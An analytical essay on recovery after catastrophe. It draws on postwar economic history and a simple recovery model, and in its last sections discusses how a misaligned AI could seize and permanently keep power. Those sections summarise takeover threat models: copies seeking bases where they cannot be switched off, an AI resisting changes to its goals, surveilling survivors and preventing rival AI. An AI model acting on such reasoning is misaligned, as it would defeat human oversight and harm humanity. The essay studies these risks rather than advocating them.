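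The same formula suggests that physical destruction caused only a small part of the postwar slump. Japan lost about a quarter of its national wealth, which should have reduced output by about 9%, but output per head fell by nearly half. Much of the difference probably came from shortages of fuel and raw materials, broken transport and the collapse of trade. In 1947 industry in the western zones of Germany produced only about a third of its 1938 output, partly because of price controls, rationing and Allied ceilings on production. Removing such obstacles takes much less time than replacing factories, but a hostile power could keep them in place for as long as it wanted, which gives premise 1 some support.

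The best-known explanation is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe $13 billion between 1948 and 1951. According to Crafts (2011), historians have changed their opinion of it twice. They first described it as a massive success. In 1984 Alan Milward argued that the money had little direct effect on growth, and Barry Eichengreen and several collaborators then shifted attention to the policies that came with the money.

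Marshall Plan aid was modest. Ritschl reports in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* that it hardly exceeded 2.5% of the recipients' output and accounted for less than a fifth of their investment. American aid had actually been larger per year in the years just before the Plan. Reconstruction money also seems to have had little effect on the relative size of Japan's bombed cities. Davis and Weinstein estimate that it added less than one percentage point to the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55% to 96%.

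J. Bradford De Long and Eichengreen argue that the Marshall Plan worked mainly through its conditions, which pushed governments to stabilize their finances and free their markets. American administrators also had some control over investment. Each recipient country paid for its deliveries in its own currency into a fund, which the administrators could direct to industries short of capacity. If they also tied the aid to wage restraint, firms would have had more to invest. Ritschl accepts that such conditions may have sped up Europe's return to its normal growth path but is less sure that they raised that path.

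Ritschl's account of the Plan's politics bears more directly on premise 1. American planners at first intended to cut back German heavy industry, and French planners hoped to shift the centre of European steelmaking to France. But Europe needed German coal, steel and machinery, and while German industry ran far below capacity, the United States had to ship these goods across the Atlantic. Germany's neighbours, however, saw any rebuilding beyond the minimum as a future threat.

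The United States kept troops in Europe and linked aid to freer trade, the reconstruction of West Germany and a standstill on reparations and war debts for as long as Germany stayed divided. Ritschl interprets the Marshall Plan as a commitment device, under which France and the others could let Germany rebuild without trusting it, because Germany was in no position to break its commitments. If he is right, Germany's defeat not only stopped the damage but also made it safe for its victims to use German industry in their own recovery.

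The economist Mancur Olson thought that defeat could also help the loser. He argued that cartels, unions and lobbies accumulate in a country that stays stable for a long time, and that they slow growth by protecting their members' share of income. Defeat and occupation, in his view, destroy these groups. This would explain why Germany and Japan grew faster after the war than Britain, whose interest groups had survived.

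*Exploring the "Phoenix Factor" with the Collective Goods Perspective* (Kugler and Arbetman, 1989) tested Olson's idea on developed countries that had suffered massive economic losses in war. Countries with more economic destruction recovered faster, as growth theory predicts, but the destruction of political structures added nothing to the explanation, so Kugler and Arbetman rejected Olson's argument "somewhat reluctantly". Their result counts against the view that defeat itself produces growth, but Premise 1 requires only that the aggressor lose the power to do harm.

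### Poorer countries and lasting local harm

The countries that rebounded quickly were mostly already rich. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, 2013) examines the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. The most developed belligerents recovered economically within a generation, and foreign aid contributed little. Less developed ones recovered only partially, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty from which only massive, sustained aid might have lifted them. The Second World War may therefore be a poor guide even to other wars. It could be a worse guide to a catastrophe that wrecked every rich country at once, since the survivors would have no undamaged economy to trade with or borrow from.

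More recent wars also give little sign of a general phoenix factor. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, examined 135 conflicts over the past 75 years and found that output fell by 12% on average and had not recovered after a decade. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, put the loss at about 7% after five years. They also studied the aftermath of 158 conflicts and found little evidence of the investment boom that growth theory predicts. People went back to work, but many firms could not finance new equipment.

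Even in Japan, where whole cities recovered, some neighbourhoods suffered lasting damage. The raids on Tokyo in 1945 killed about 100,000 people and destroyed the homes of about 2.5 million. *Destruction from Above* (Harada, Ito and Smith, 2019) uses aerial photographs to measure the damage to each neighbourhood. It finds that, decades later, the most heavily bombed neighbourhoods had more crime, higher unemployment and lower levels of education. Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes the effects in a later version of the study as modest. The effects may have lasted partly because no government programme compensated the victims.

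Research on other bombed countries, which Smith also reviews, gives mixed results. Bombed cities in West Germany regained their population much as Japanese ones did, but cities in East Germany followed a different course, perhaps because central planning held back housing. Researchers found a long-run effect in northern Laos, but not in southern Laos or Vietnam. In Cambodia, unexploded bombs seem to have held back development, rather than the original destruction, because they made some of the most fertile land too dangerous to farm long after the bombing ended.

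Population figures can also make recovery look more complete than it was. All the belligerents that Kugler and colleagues studied eventually made up their demographic losses, but later births do not restore the people who died, and national totals do not show which communities disappeared. Poland regained its prewar population, but not its prewar Jewish community of more than three million. There are still fewer Jews in the world than in 1939.

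### Recovery after the attacks had stopped

Almost all of this evidence comes from countries whose attackers had stopped attacking. Organski and Kugler count their 15 to 20 years from the end of a war. Davis and Weinstein chose the bombing of Japan partly because it was clearly temporary. The heaviest raids came in the last five months of the war, and there were none after the surrender. Their coefficient of −1 therefore describes how a city responds to one period of destruction followed by years of peace, and we can't use it to estimate how fast Hiroshima would have recovered if it had been bombed again every few years.

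This is a selection problem. If every country in a study was free to rebuild, the study can show how long rebuilding takes and which countries manage it best, but not whether recovery required the aggressor's removal.

Balima and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. They found that output gradually rebounded where peace lasted and failed to recover where fighting resumed. This fits Premise 1, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Countries with weak governments and poor economies may be more likely to return to war, and more likely to recover badly whether or not they do. A failed recovery may also help restart the fighting. Also, many of these conflicts were civil wars, in which it is often hard to identify a single aggressor.

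## Recoveries without the aggressor's defeat, and conquests without recovery

To test whether recovery requires the aggressor's defeat, we need countries whose attackers kept their power. There should be many, because most wars end without total victory. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) cites Paul Pillar's 1983 finding that most wars end in a negotiated settlement. Min's *Words of War* puts the share at two-thirds for wars between states over the last two centuries. CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?* reports, using Uppsala Conflict Data Program data, that only 30% of wars between states end in victory for either side.

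These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A negotiated end can follow a clear defeat, as when Russia gave up southern Manchuria and half of Sakhalin to Japan in 1905. More importantly, most wars do too little damage to be good evidence about recovery from catastrophe. The median war lasts about four months, according to Weisiger, and the 10% of wars that are both long and intense account for 86% of battle deaths. The useful cases are the few in which a society suffered enormous losses and the attacker either remained in power next door or stayed in the society's territory.

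### South Korea after 1953

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and three years of fighting killed more than two million people. According to K-Developedia, a website on Korea's economic development, the war damaged 42 to 44% of the South's production facilities. The armistice of July 1953 left the North Korean government in power, and no peace treaty has followed.

South Korea's recovery was slow at first. Seth, in *An Unpromising Recovery*, reports growth of about 4% a year between 1953 and 1961, or less than 2% per head, which brought the South back to its prewar level by the late 1950s. Seth blames corruption, political turmoil and a policy of blocking imports. North Korea, the aggressor, rebuilt faster in these years. The South's economy then grew much faster under the military government that seized power in 1961. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development,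 puts the South's growth at nearly 8% a year, with output falling in only two years out of four decades. Output per head rose from $67 in 1953 to $23,067 in 2012, according to The Star's *Korea rises as global tech powerhouse* (2013). Part of that increase is inflation, but South Korea did go from being one of the world's poorest countries to one of its richer ones.

South Korea's output recovered even though the aggressor survived. The country also stayed free of outside rule, although its own governments were authoritarian for most of the period before 1987.

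North Korea remained dangerous throughout. It sent commandos to kill the South's president in 1968 and blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987. The American alliance is probably the main reason the North did not invade again. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South in 1953 and kept troops there. In the early years it also paid the entire cost of the South's large army, according to Seth, and financed most of the government's budget. A country without such an ally would have had to fund its own defence with money it needed for rebuilding.

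### Finland beside the Soviet Union

Finland had no ally of that kind. The Soviet Union attacked it in November 1939 and took part of its territory. Finland joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and was close to defeat when it signed an armistice in September 1944. According to Hjerppe's *An Economic History of Finland*, the country lost a tenth of its territory in the war and had 400,000 evacuees to resettle.

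Finland also had to pay reparations in goods that the Soviet Union chose. Mitrunen (2024), in *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility*, puts the cost at an average of 4% of output a year from 1944 to 1952. Two-thirds of the demand was for ships, machinery, cables and other metal goods, although the metal industry had supplied only 2.3% of Finland's prewar exports. When the Finns asked to negotiate, a Soviet engineer answered that Finland could either deliver the goods "or be occupied". A Soviet-dominated control commission supervised the country's internal affairs until 1947, according to Country Studies, and eight leading politicians stood trial for war crimes.

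Finland's output per head nevertheless passed its 1938 level in 1946, eight years before Germany's did, according to Maddison's figures as cited in *The Soviet Union after 1945* (Harrison 2006). The economy grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid because of the political situation, but foreign loans, mostly from Sweden and later the United States, were large enough to cover about 60% of the reparations burden before 1948. The country kept its parliament and elections, while its leaders took care not to provoke Moscow.

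Mitrunen even finds lasting gains from the reparations. The industries that had to expand for Soviet orders kept growing faster than other Finnish industries after the deliveries ended. The same industries in Norway, which made no such deliveries, showed no comparable change. Children from the places most exposed to the orders got more education and earned more as adults. These comparisons are mainly between parts of Finland, so they cannot show whether the whole country would have been richer if it had kept the goods.

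The Soviet Union had reasons not to press harder. Its own heavy industry was in ruins, and it badly needed Finnish products. The Finns had also shown twice that they would fight, which would have made an occupation difficult. The Soviet Union extended the reparations deadline from six years to eight and reduced the total in 1948.

### Eastern Europe under Soviet rule

Eastern Europe is a useful test because the Soviet Union, which was undefeated, held it by force after 1945 and for several years took a share of what it produced. Germany did most of the wartime damage there, so the Soviet Union is not the perpetrator in the same sense, although it invaded Poland alongside Germany in 1939.

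That share varied widely. Domonkos (2024), in *A gazdasági újjáépítés nehézségei Közép- és Kelet-Európában a második világháború után (1945-1948)*, gives 17% for Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. The English abstract calls this a share of national income, but the Hungarian text calls it a share of the state budget, which would be a much lighter burden. East Germany paid far more. Lecture notes from the University of Münster, *Wirtschaftsgeschichte der DDR und Wiedervereinigung* (2022), put East Germany's reparations at almost 49% of output in 1946 and 38% in 1947, and they continued until 1953. The occupiers also dismantled 22% of its 1944 production capacity.

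Most economies that the war had shattered still returned to their prewar output within five years, according to a commentary at VoxEU. Growth was then fast in both the East and the West, but Eastern Europe fell behind. Before the war, East Germany's output per head had been 3% above West Germany's, according to the CIA's *Comparison of the National Products of East and West Germany*, but it lagged badly from the first years of rebuilding. By 1950, East German industry had 72% of its 1936 capital, while West German industry had 122%.

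Soviet extraction and partition both contributed to the gap. Partition cut East German factories off from their suppliers and their largest market. For the region as a whole, Vonyo (2017), in *War and socialism*, attributes the lag of the 1950s and 1960s mainly to low investment and weak reconstruction, which he traces partly to a shortage of workers after wartime deaths and expulsions. Czechoslovakia made up its population losses only in the 1960s, and Poland took even longer.

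Self-government did not return for more than forty years. By 1950 Poland and Czechoslovakia were one-party states, though Czechoslovakia had been a democracy until 1938. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and another in Hungary in 1956, and in 1968 they invaded Czechoslovakia to end its reforms. People in these countries could rebuild a steelworks under Soviet rule, but they could not choose a government that Moscow opposed until 1989, when Moscow stopped imposing its choice. In Eastern Europe, Premise 1 therefore fails for output but holds up fairly well for self-government.

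### Mexico after the Spanish conquest

Unlike the Soviet Union, which eventually withdrew from Eastern Europe, the Spanish stayed in Mexico after conquering it. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men, and two years later his force, with many thousands of Indigenous allies, took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest range from about 5 million to the 25 million that Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah proposed. By the early seventeenth century about a million Indigenous people remained, a loss of between 80% and 96%.

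Most historians attribute the majority of these deaths to disease. Smallpox arrived in 1520, during the war, and two epidemics of a disease Nahuatl speakers called *cocoliztli*, in 1545 and 1576, may have killed even more people. Nobody can calculate disease's exact share, because the causes worked together. Forced labour, hunger and resettlement made people more likely to die of infection and less likely to have children afterwards.

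The conquerors did not plan the epidemics and were harmed by them, because they depended on Indigenous labour and tribute. In 1542 the Spanish Crown banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and tried to limit the colonists' power over them. Even without a conqueror, repeated epidemics might have delayed recovery for generations. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and much of the continent took 150 years or more to regain its earlier population because plague kept returning.

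Mexico's population began to grow again around the middle of the seventeenth century. If it was 5 million before the conquest, it returned to that level by about 1800, though the total by then included many people of Spanish and African descent. If it was 25 million, it did not return to that level until around 1950.

Spanish rule is a much clearer cause of the loss of self-government. It lasted 300 years, and when Mexico became independent in 1821, power passed mainly to people of Spanish descent. Many Indigenous towns had kept their own councils, but no Indigenous state returned.

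### The settlement of Australia

Britain founded its first Australian colony at Sydney in 1788. Estimates of the Indigenous population then range from about 300,000 to more than a million, and by the 1920s fewer than 100,000 remained. As in Mexico, disease probably killed the most people. A smallpox outbreak in 1789 may have killed half the Aboriginal people around Sydney, and historians still disagree about how it started.

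Violence played a larger part than these figures suggest. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia have documented massacres that killed more than 10,000 Aboriginal people between 1788 and 1930, and their count leaves out attacks with fewer than six deaths. Settlers also took the land, along with its water and the animals and plants that people ate. The Spanish in Mexico needed the people they had conquered, but most Australian settlers wanted pasture for sheep and cattle and saw the inhabitants as an obstacle.

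Holding the land was enough to prevent recovery, so the settlers did not need a plan to do it. Later governments also controlled where many Aboriginal people could live, work and marry, and officials took children from their families until about 1970. The Indigenous population has been growing for most of the past century and reached about 984,000 in 2021, partly because more people now identify as Indigenous. If the population was 750,000 in 1788, a commonly used figure, it took well over 200 years to recover. Self-government has not returned, although courts and parliaments have recognized Indigenous title to large areas of land since the 1970s.

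The territory's output, by contrast, rose enormously. By the late nineteenth century Australia had one of the highest incomes per head in the world, and almost all of that income went to the settlers. Output figures alone would not reveal that a catastrophe had taken place.

### A model of recovery

A small model can show how a surviving perpetrator slows or prevents a recovery. In the model, output has recovered when it returns to its earlier path. Harrison uses the same measure for the Soviet Union, following the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy. Jánossy argued that planners who considered recovery complete at the prewar level misjudged how much fast growth was still to come.

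Let *L* be the share of output that the catastrophe destroys, *g* the yearly growth rate while rebuilding, and *n* the trend growth rate of the old path. Let *d* be the *continuing damage rate*, the share of output that a surviving perpetrator goes on destroying or taking each year. Output starts at 1 − *L* of the old path and grows at *g* − *d*, while the path itself rises at *n*. The time needed to regain the path is then

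*T* = −ln(1 − *L*) / (*g* − *d* − *n*)

and there is no recovery if *d* is at least *g* − *n*.

Suppose a catastrophe destroys 40% of output, rebuilding brings growth of 7% a year, and the old trend was 2%. If the damage stops, recovery takes about 10 years (0.51 / 0.05). If damage continues at 3% a year, recovery takes about 26 years. At 4% it takes about 51 years, and at 5% it never happens. Near this threshold, a small increase in damage greatly lengthens recovery.

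A country at the 5% rate might look unhindered, because its output would still grow by 2% a year and would pass the prewar level after about 26 years. But output would stay 40% below its old growth path forever. The perpetrator would need a damage rate of at least 7% to keep output from ever regaining even its prewar level.

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is crude in several ways. It treats taking goods the same as destroying the means of making them. Bombing a factory reduces output in every later year, whereas a levy on this year's goods lowers future output only if it reduces investment. If each unit of capital adds about a third of a unit to yearly output, a levy of 4% of output taken entirely from investment would slow growth by about 1.3 percentage points, and *T* in the example would be about 14 years instead of 51. This helps explain how Finland could pay 4% of its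 output a year and still recover quickly.

The model also omits deaths, so colonial Australia would count as a success. It omits lost institutions, such as courts, schools and banks, whose absence could keep *g* low for decades. It assumes that growth stays constant during rebuilding, but growth tends to slow as the best opportunities run out.

For a persistent adversary, the most serious omission is that *d* does not depend on what the victims do. A perpetrator could leave people alone until their output reaches 80% of the old path and then destroy whatever they add. In the example, the victims would rebuild for about six years with no damage, and *d* would look like zero, but they would never recover.

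### How the damage can stop without a defeat

Premise 1 is too strong as a claim about output. The model requires only that *d* fall below *g* − *n*, and defeating the perpetrator is one way to achieve this. States have also stopped doing harm for other reasons, including exhaustion, deterrence, a leader's death, a change of aims, internal collapse, and dependence on the victims' labour.

Exhaustion and a leader's death both helped to end the Korean War. Slantchev argues from a formal model that a declining ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop fighting, even for a state that has not lost. According to The Insider, the war was consuming nearly a third of China's budget, and Mao Zedong would have accepted an armistice in 1952 if the decision had been his. But Stalin, who bore little of the war's burden, urged his allies to hold out. He died on 5 March 1953, and the new leaders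 in Moscow formally decided to end the war two weeks later, according to a historian interviewed by American RadioWorks. Stanley argues more broadly in *Ending the Korean War* that wars can drag on until the governing group changes in at least one warring country.

A leader's death does not always have this effect. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia died in 1855, during the Crimean War, after refusing to negotiate. His successor's diplomats met the enemy in Vienna that March. *Words of War* recounts that neither side would make significant concessions, and the war continued into 1856.

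Since 1953, deterrence has kept the damage to South Korea small, but it has not reduced North Korea's ability to cause more, and the North has built nuclear weapons.

The Allied occupiers of Germany, though not the perpetrators of the war, are an example of changed aims. After 1947 they stopped restricting German industry and began to support its recovery, as VoxEU describes, although Germany had done nothing to force the change.

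Internal collapse freed Eastern Europe without any foreign army defeating the Soviet Union. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to send troops to save the region's communist governments, and at the end of 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev's decision was also a change of aims, which economic trouble at home had helped to bring about, so the two causes overlap in practice.

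The Spanish Crown depended on its victims' labour in Mexico, which restrained it, though not enough to prevent the population from collapsing. Such dependence gives a perpetrator a motive to keep people alive and working, but not to let them govern themselves. Cattle stations in northern Australia similarly relied on Aboriginal workers, and many Aboriginal communities were able to stay on their own land, under the station owners' control.

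Most of these restraints can fail later. An exhausted state can regain its strength, a deterrent works only while someone maintains it, and a new leader can return to the old aims. These restraints also depend on the perpetrator having mortal leaders, limited resources or a need for human workers, which might not be true of an AI.

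## Why a misaligned AI might never stop preventing recovery

The argument that an AI could be free of these restraints developed over about twenty years. Most of the people who made it were asking how an AI might take power and wrote less about what would happen to any survivors. The claim that people would never recover therefore relies partly on arguments first made to answer other questions.

### How the argument developed

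Bostrom's *Existential risks* sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He calls a danger *endurable* if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and *terminal* if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. He counts a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade". The Reich qualifies because it ends after a decade. If nobody could ever remove it, it would be terminal for the peoples under it, much like permanent enslavement, one of Bostrom's examples of a terminal danger to one group.

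When *Superintelligence* introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in 2014, Bostrom was also asking whether the holder would use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he thinks that much of what stops people from exploiting such a lead would not apply to an artificial system. People hesitate to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI might instead have a goal that makes every added unit of resources worth as much as the last. If it controlled half the world's resources, it would accept a 40% chance of losing everything for a 60% chance of controlling all of them. But this depends entirely on the goal, and an AI that wanted something modest could be more cautious than any human government.

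In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed at alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) on the "first critical try". Scientists usually solve hard problems after many failures, but an AI able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the failure. The world wars did allow a second attempt, because after the settlement of 1919 failed, the victors could try occupation instead in 1945.

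Yudkowsky also thinks that a sufficiently capable AI could easily make itself independent of human industry. In his usual example, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. These form the first of a series of microscopic machines, which eventually spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Nobody has built such machines, and the example relies on theoretical work about what physics would allow. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try but, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks they can learn something about alignment from earlier failures.

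In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined even if they were no cleverer than people. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Training an AI takes so much computing power that the same computers can then run many copies of it. Using a colleague's estimates of the computing power needed for training and for running an AI, Karnofsky calculated that the amount used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to buy more computers. Karnofsky assumed, without calculating it, that the copies would work together against people. He also thought they would first need a base where nobody could switch them off, such as property rented by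 human allies.

### The step from seized power to permanent disempowerment

Carlsmith's six steps combine much of this into one argument. The table gives his original 2021 probabilities and their running product, which is the chance of getting as far as each step.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
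| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

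The fifth step in Carlsmith's argument goes from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is far worse. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. His numbers imply about an 8% chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 without going on to disempower humanity permanently.

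This step also combines two claims, that AI systems take power from nearly everyone and that people never get it back. Carlsmith gives a single figure, 40%, for both together. That could mean a 50% chance of a takeover and an 80% chance that it lasts, in which case 10% of the cases that reach this step would end in a temporary takeover. It could also mean an 80% chance of a takeover and a 50% chance that it lasts, in which case 40% would end in a temporary takeover, the same share as in a permanent one.

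He gives few separate reasons for permanence. The clearest concerns cases where people cannot remove a misaligned AI and agree to share power with it. He doubts this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reason to gain more power and would keep getting opportunities as long as it existed. He also points out that people could lose power without any single AI ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them even though no single human institution rules the world.

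These are good reasons to doubt that people would quickly regain power. But many empires also had reasons and opportunities to keep power, and they fell anyway. To show that an AI would rule permanently, one has to explain why what ended those empires would not end the AI's rule.

### How a set of goals could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, tries to explain how rule could last that long. *Lock-in* means making a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about a world that has it:

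1. It will be possible to preserve detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AGI systems that would competently pursue those goals until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. Such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the leading economic and military powers agreed to create it and made it strong enough to defend itself.

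The first claim relies on ordinary error correction. Suppose a computer stores a piece of information in several places, each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the computer uses the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five, about once in 100,000. A few more copies make a wrong majority extremely rare, so the computer can use the majority version to replace faulty copies. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hit the building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would also need copies in many distant places.

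The third claim relies on dominance. An institution with no military or economic equal could produce enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber its possible opponents, and use them to watch anyone who might become a threat. Finnveden and colleagues name three exceptions: alien civilizations might be stronger when the institution meets them, usable resources will eventually run out, and some unknown physical event might disrupt the whole universe. None of these is likely to help people within the next few million years.

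They are less confident about the second claim, and all three claims are about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. They also decline to discuss whether a stable institution could form after an AI takeover, so applying their work to a misaligned AI takes further argument. They assume that people have learned to align at least human-level systems, but a takeover would probably happen because people had not. A misaligned AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would then have an alignment problem of its own. It could run copies of itself instead, but it might have to give up some improvements.

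The AI would also lack the initial agreement among the great powers, so it would have to gain uncontested dominance against their wishes or trick them into granting it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore gives some support to premise 3, that an AI would keep a decisive advantage, but none to premise 2, that it could gain one.

### Testing the human exits against an AI

Running out of resources could still stop an AI that had not yet won. Carlsmith notes that factories for advanced computer chips cost billions of dollars, and that developing weapons takes laboratories, workers and time. After a victory, the AI's main expense might be watching the people who remained. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that computing power at least comparable to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one constant watcher for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion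 a year, roughly seven times the world's output.

Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. After ten years at those rates, watching everyone would cost between about $2 trillion and $117 trillion a year. If only 10 million people survived, watching them all would cost less than $1 trillion a year even at 2022 prices. An AI with an economy similar in size to today's could afford that indefinitely, and it might not need to watch everyone.

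Deterrence works by threatening something that the other side is unwilling to lose. Carlsmith observes that an AI with copies in many places might have no "return address" for retaliation, and that biological weapons would not harm it. People would have some advantages too, since the world's infrastructure suits them best. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a possible future where people keep weapons so destructive, and so likely to survive a first attack, that AI systems leave the Earth to them. The AI systems would then lack a full decisive strategic advantage. Deterrence could therefore protect people if premise 2 is false, but would help little if it is true.

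Death would not remove a misaligned AI as it removes human leaders, because an AI does not age and its copies would protect it from accidents and assassins. But it is uncertain how much difference death makes even for human rulers, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites two very different assessments. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, calculates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictatorships would soon end in some other way even without ageing, so an AI's permanence would depend more on whether it could prevent those other endings.

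A change in the AI's goals is harder to rule out. People's goals shift as they grow older, go hungry, feel social pressure or hear new arguments. An AI would have a reason to resist changes to its own goals, since whatever it wants now is less likely to happen if it later wants something else. Perfect storage wouldn't guarantee that its goals stay the same, because an AI acting in the world has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning could change both. Its understanding of a concept could also change, and with it any goal that uses the concept.

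To prevent unwanted drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, use less experienced copies to check more experienced ones, and have copies that had heard the evidence in different orders vote on hard decisions. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt all technological progress. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate the drift, though they admit they can't identify every possible source of it. A misaligned AI might not take these precautions, particularly if it trusted its own later judgment.

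An AI might also start to treat people differently even if its goals stayed the same. The Allies began to support German industry when it suited their interests. Bales suggests that an AI might control people only while they could threaten it or do useful work for it, and then leave them alone once it became much stronger. Recovery would then depend largely on whether it left them enough land and resources to rebuild.

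Internal collapse often begins when soldiers and officials stop obeying, as hundreds of thousands of German soldiers did in 1918. An AI that had replaced such people with copies of itself would face no mutiny unless the copies came to disagree. But identical copies would share the same weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues say they are less sure about cybersecurity than about any other threat from hostile actors, because a hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralized order but not to a decentralized one.

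As long as a misaligned AI needed people to staff power stations, mines and chip factories, it would have the same motive to keep them alive as the Spanish had in Mexico. That motive would disappear once robots could do all the necessary work, including making more robots. Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important, because controlling them would give an AI many more options.

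An AI that had removed all these restraints could go on harming people indefinitely, but it would still need a reason to. The most commonly suggested reason is that people who had built one powerful AI could build another. Bales points out that people who were free to act might switch the AI off or create a competitor, so it could have a reason to control them even if it wanted nothing else from them. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky supposes that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more would have it. In that case, an AI could not make itself safe by defeating only the laboratory that built it.

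An AI with this motive would not need to suppress everything. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling parts of space beyond its control. Farming, medicine and most ordinary manufacturing would not threaten it. Under such an AI, population could return to its earlier path and output could regain much of what it had lost. But if the AI banned advanced computing, output would probably never catch up with its earlier path. Self-government would end wherever the AI saw a threat. Such an AI would resemble the perpetrator in the recovery model that does nothing until its victims have rebuilt to a certain level.

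### Karnofsky's doubts about lock-in

Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a real possibility, but in 2021 he named it as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and he called his treatment of it "hand-wavy". He expects that advanced technology could remove many of the usual causes of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and rulers' inability to see everything their subjects do. He is much less sure that technology would end attacks from outside. The economist Robin Hanson had objected to him that a government with complete control at home may still have to change to keep up with armed rivals.

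Karnofsky gives some reasons why military competition might end anyway. For example, the great powers might expect to lose too much by attacking and decide not to risk a war. He thinks that if competition continued, it might favour the most productive and aggressive beings, which would make the long-run outcome fairly predictable even though nobody had chosen it.

*AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming an institution without rivals. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage would also have no rivals, at least at first. But if several AI systems took power together, competition between them could prevent any one of them from permanently determining the future. A war between them might weaken them enough for people to rebuild, or it might ruin the land, air and water that people would need.

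### Three ways of losing power

Bales distinguishes three meanings of the claim that AI would disempower humanity. *Domination* is illegitimate power to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization.

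He uses these distinctions to criticize the inference, which people sometimes make, that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. This is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about their ability to achieve things, and one party can gain that ability without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer grows richer and more influential, and the patients gain abilities too. Anyone who predicts that AI would disempower people has to show how its gains would cause people to lose power.

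Bales argues that domination may require the AI's abilities to fall within a certain range. An AI that is too weak can't control people, and one that is strong enough may have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. He calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and considers it an open question whether it exists. An AI might pass through it gradually as its abilities grow, or never be in it at all.

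Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on how ambitious the AI's goals are. A system asked whether to make one stock trade in the next minute needs few resources, but a system with the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on time or amount, could always use more and might eventually take what people need to live. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the AI could take those resources even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to it.

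People could also lose power in one sense and keep it in another. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Population, output and self-government could recover on Earth, so the AI would not have prevented recovery. Humanity would still be disenfranchised, because it would have a say in almost nothing that happened afterwards. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

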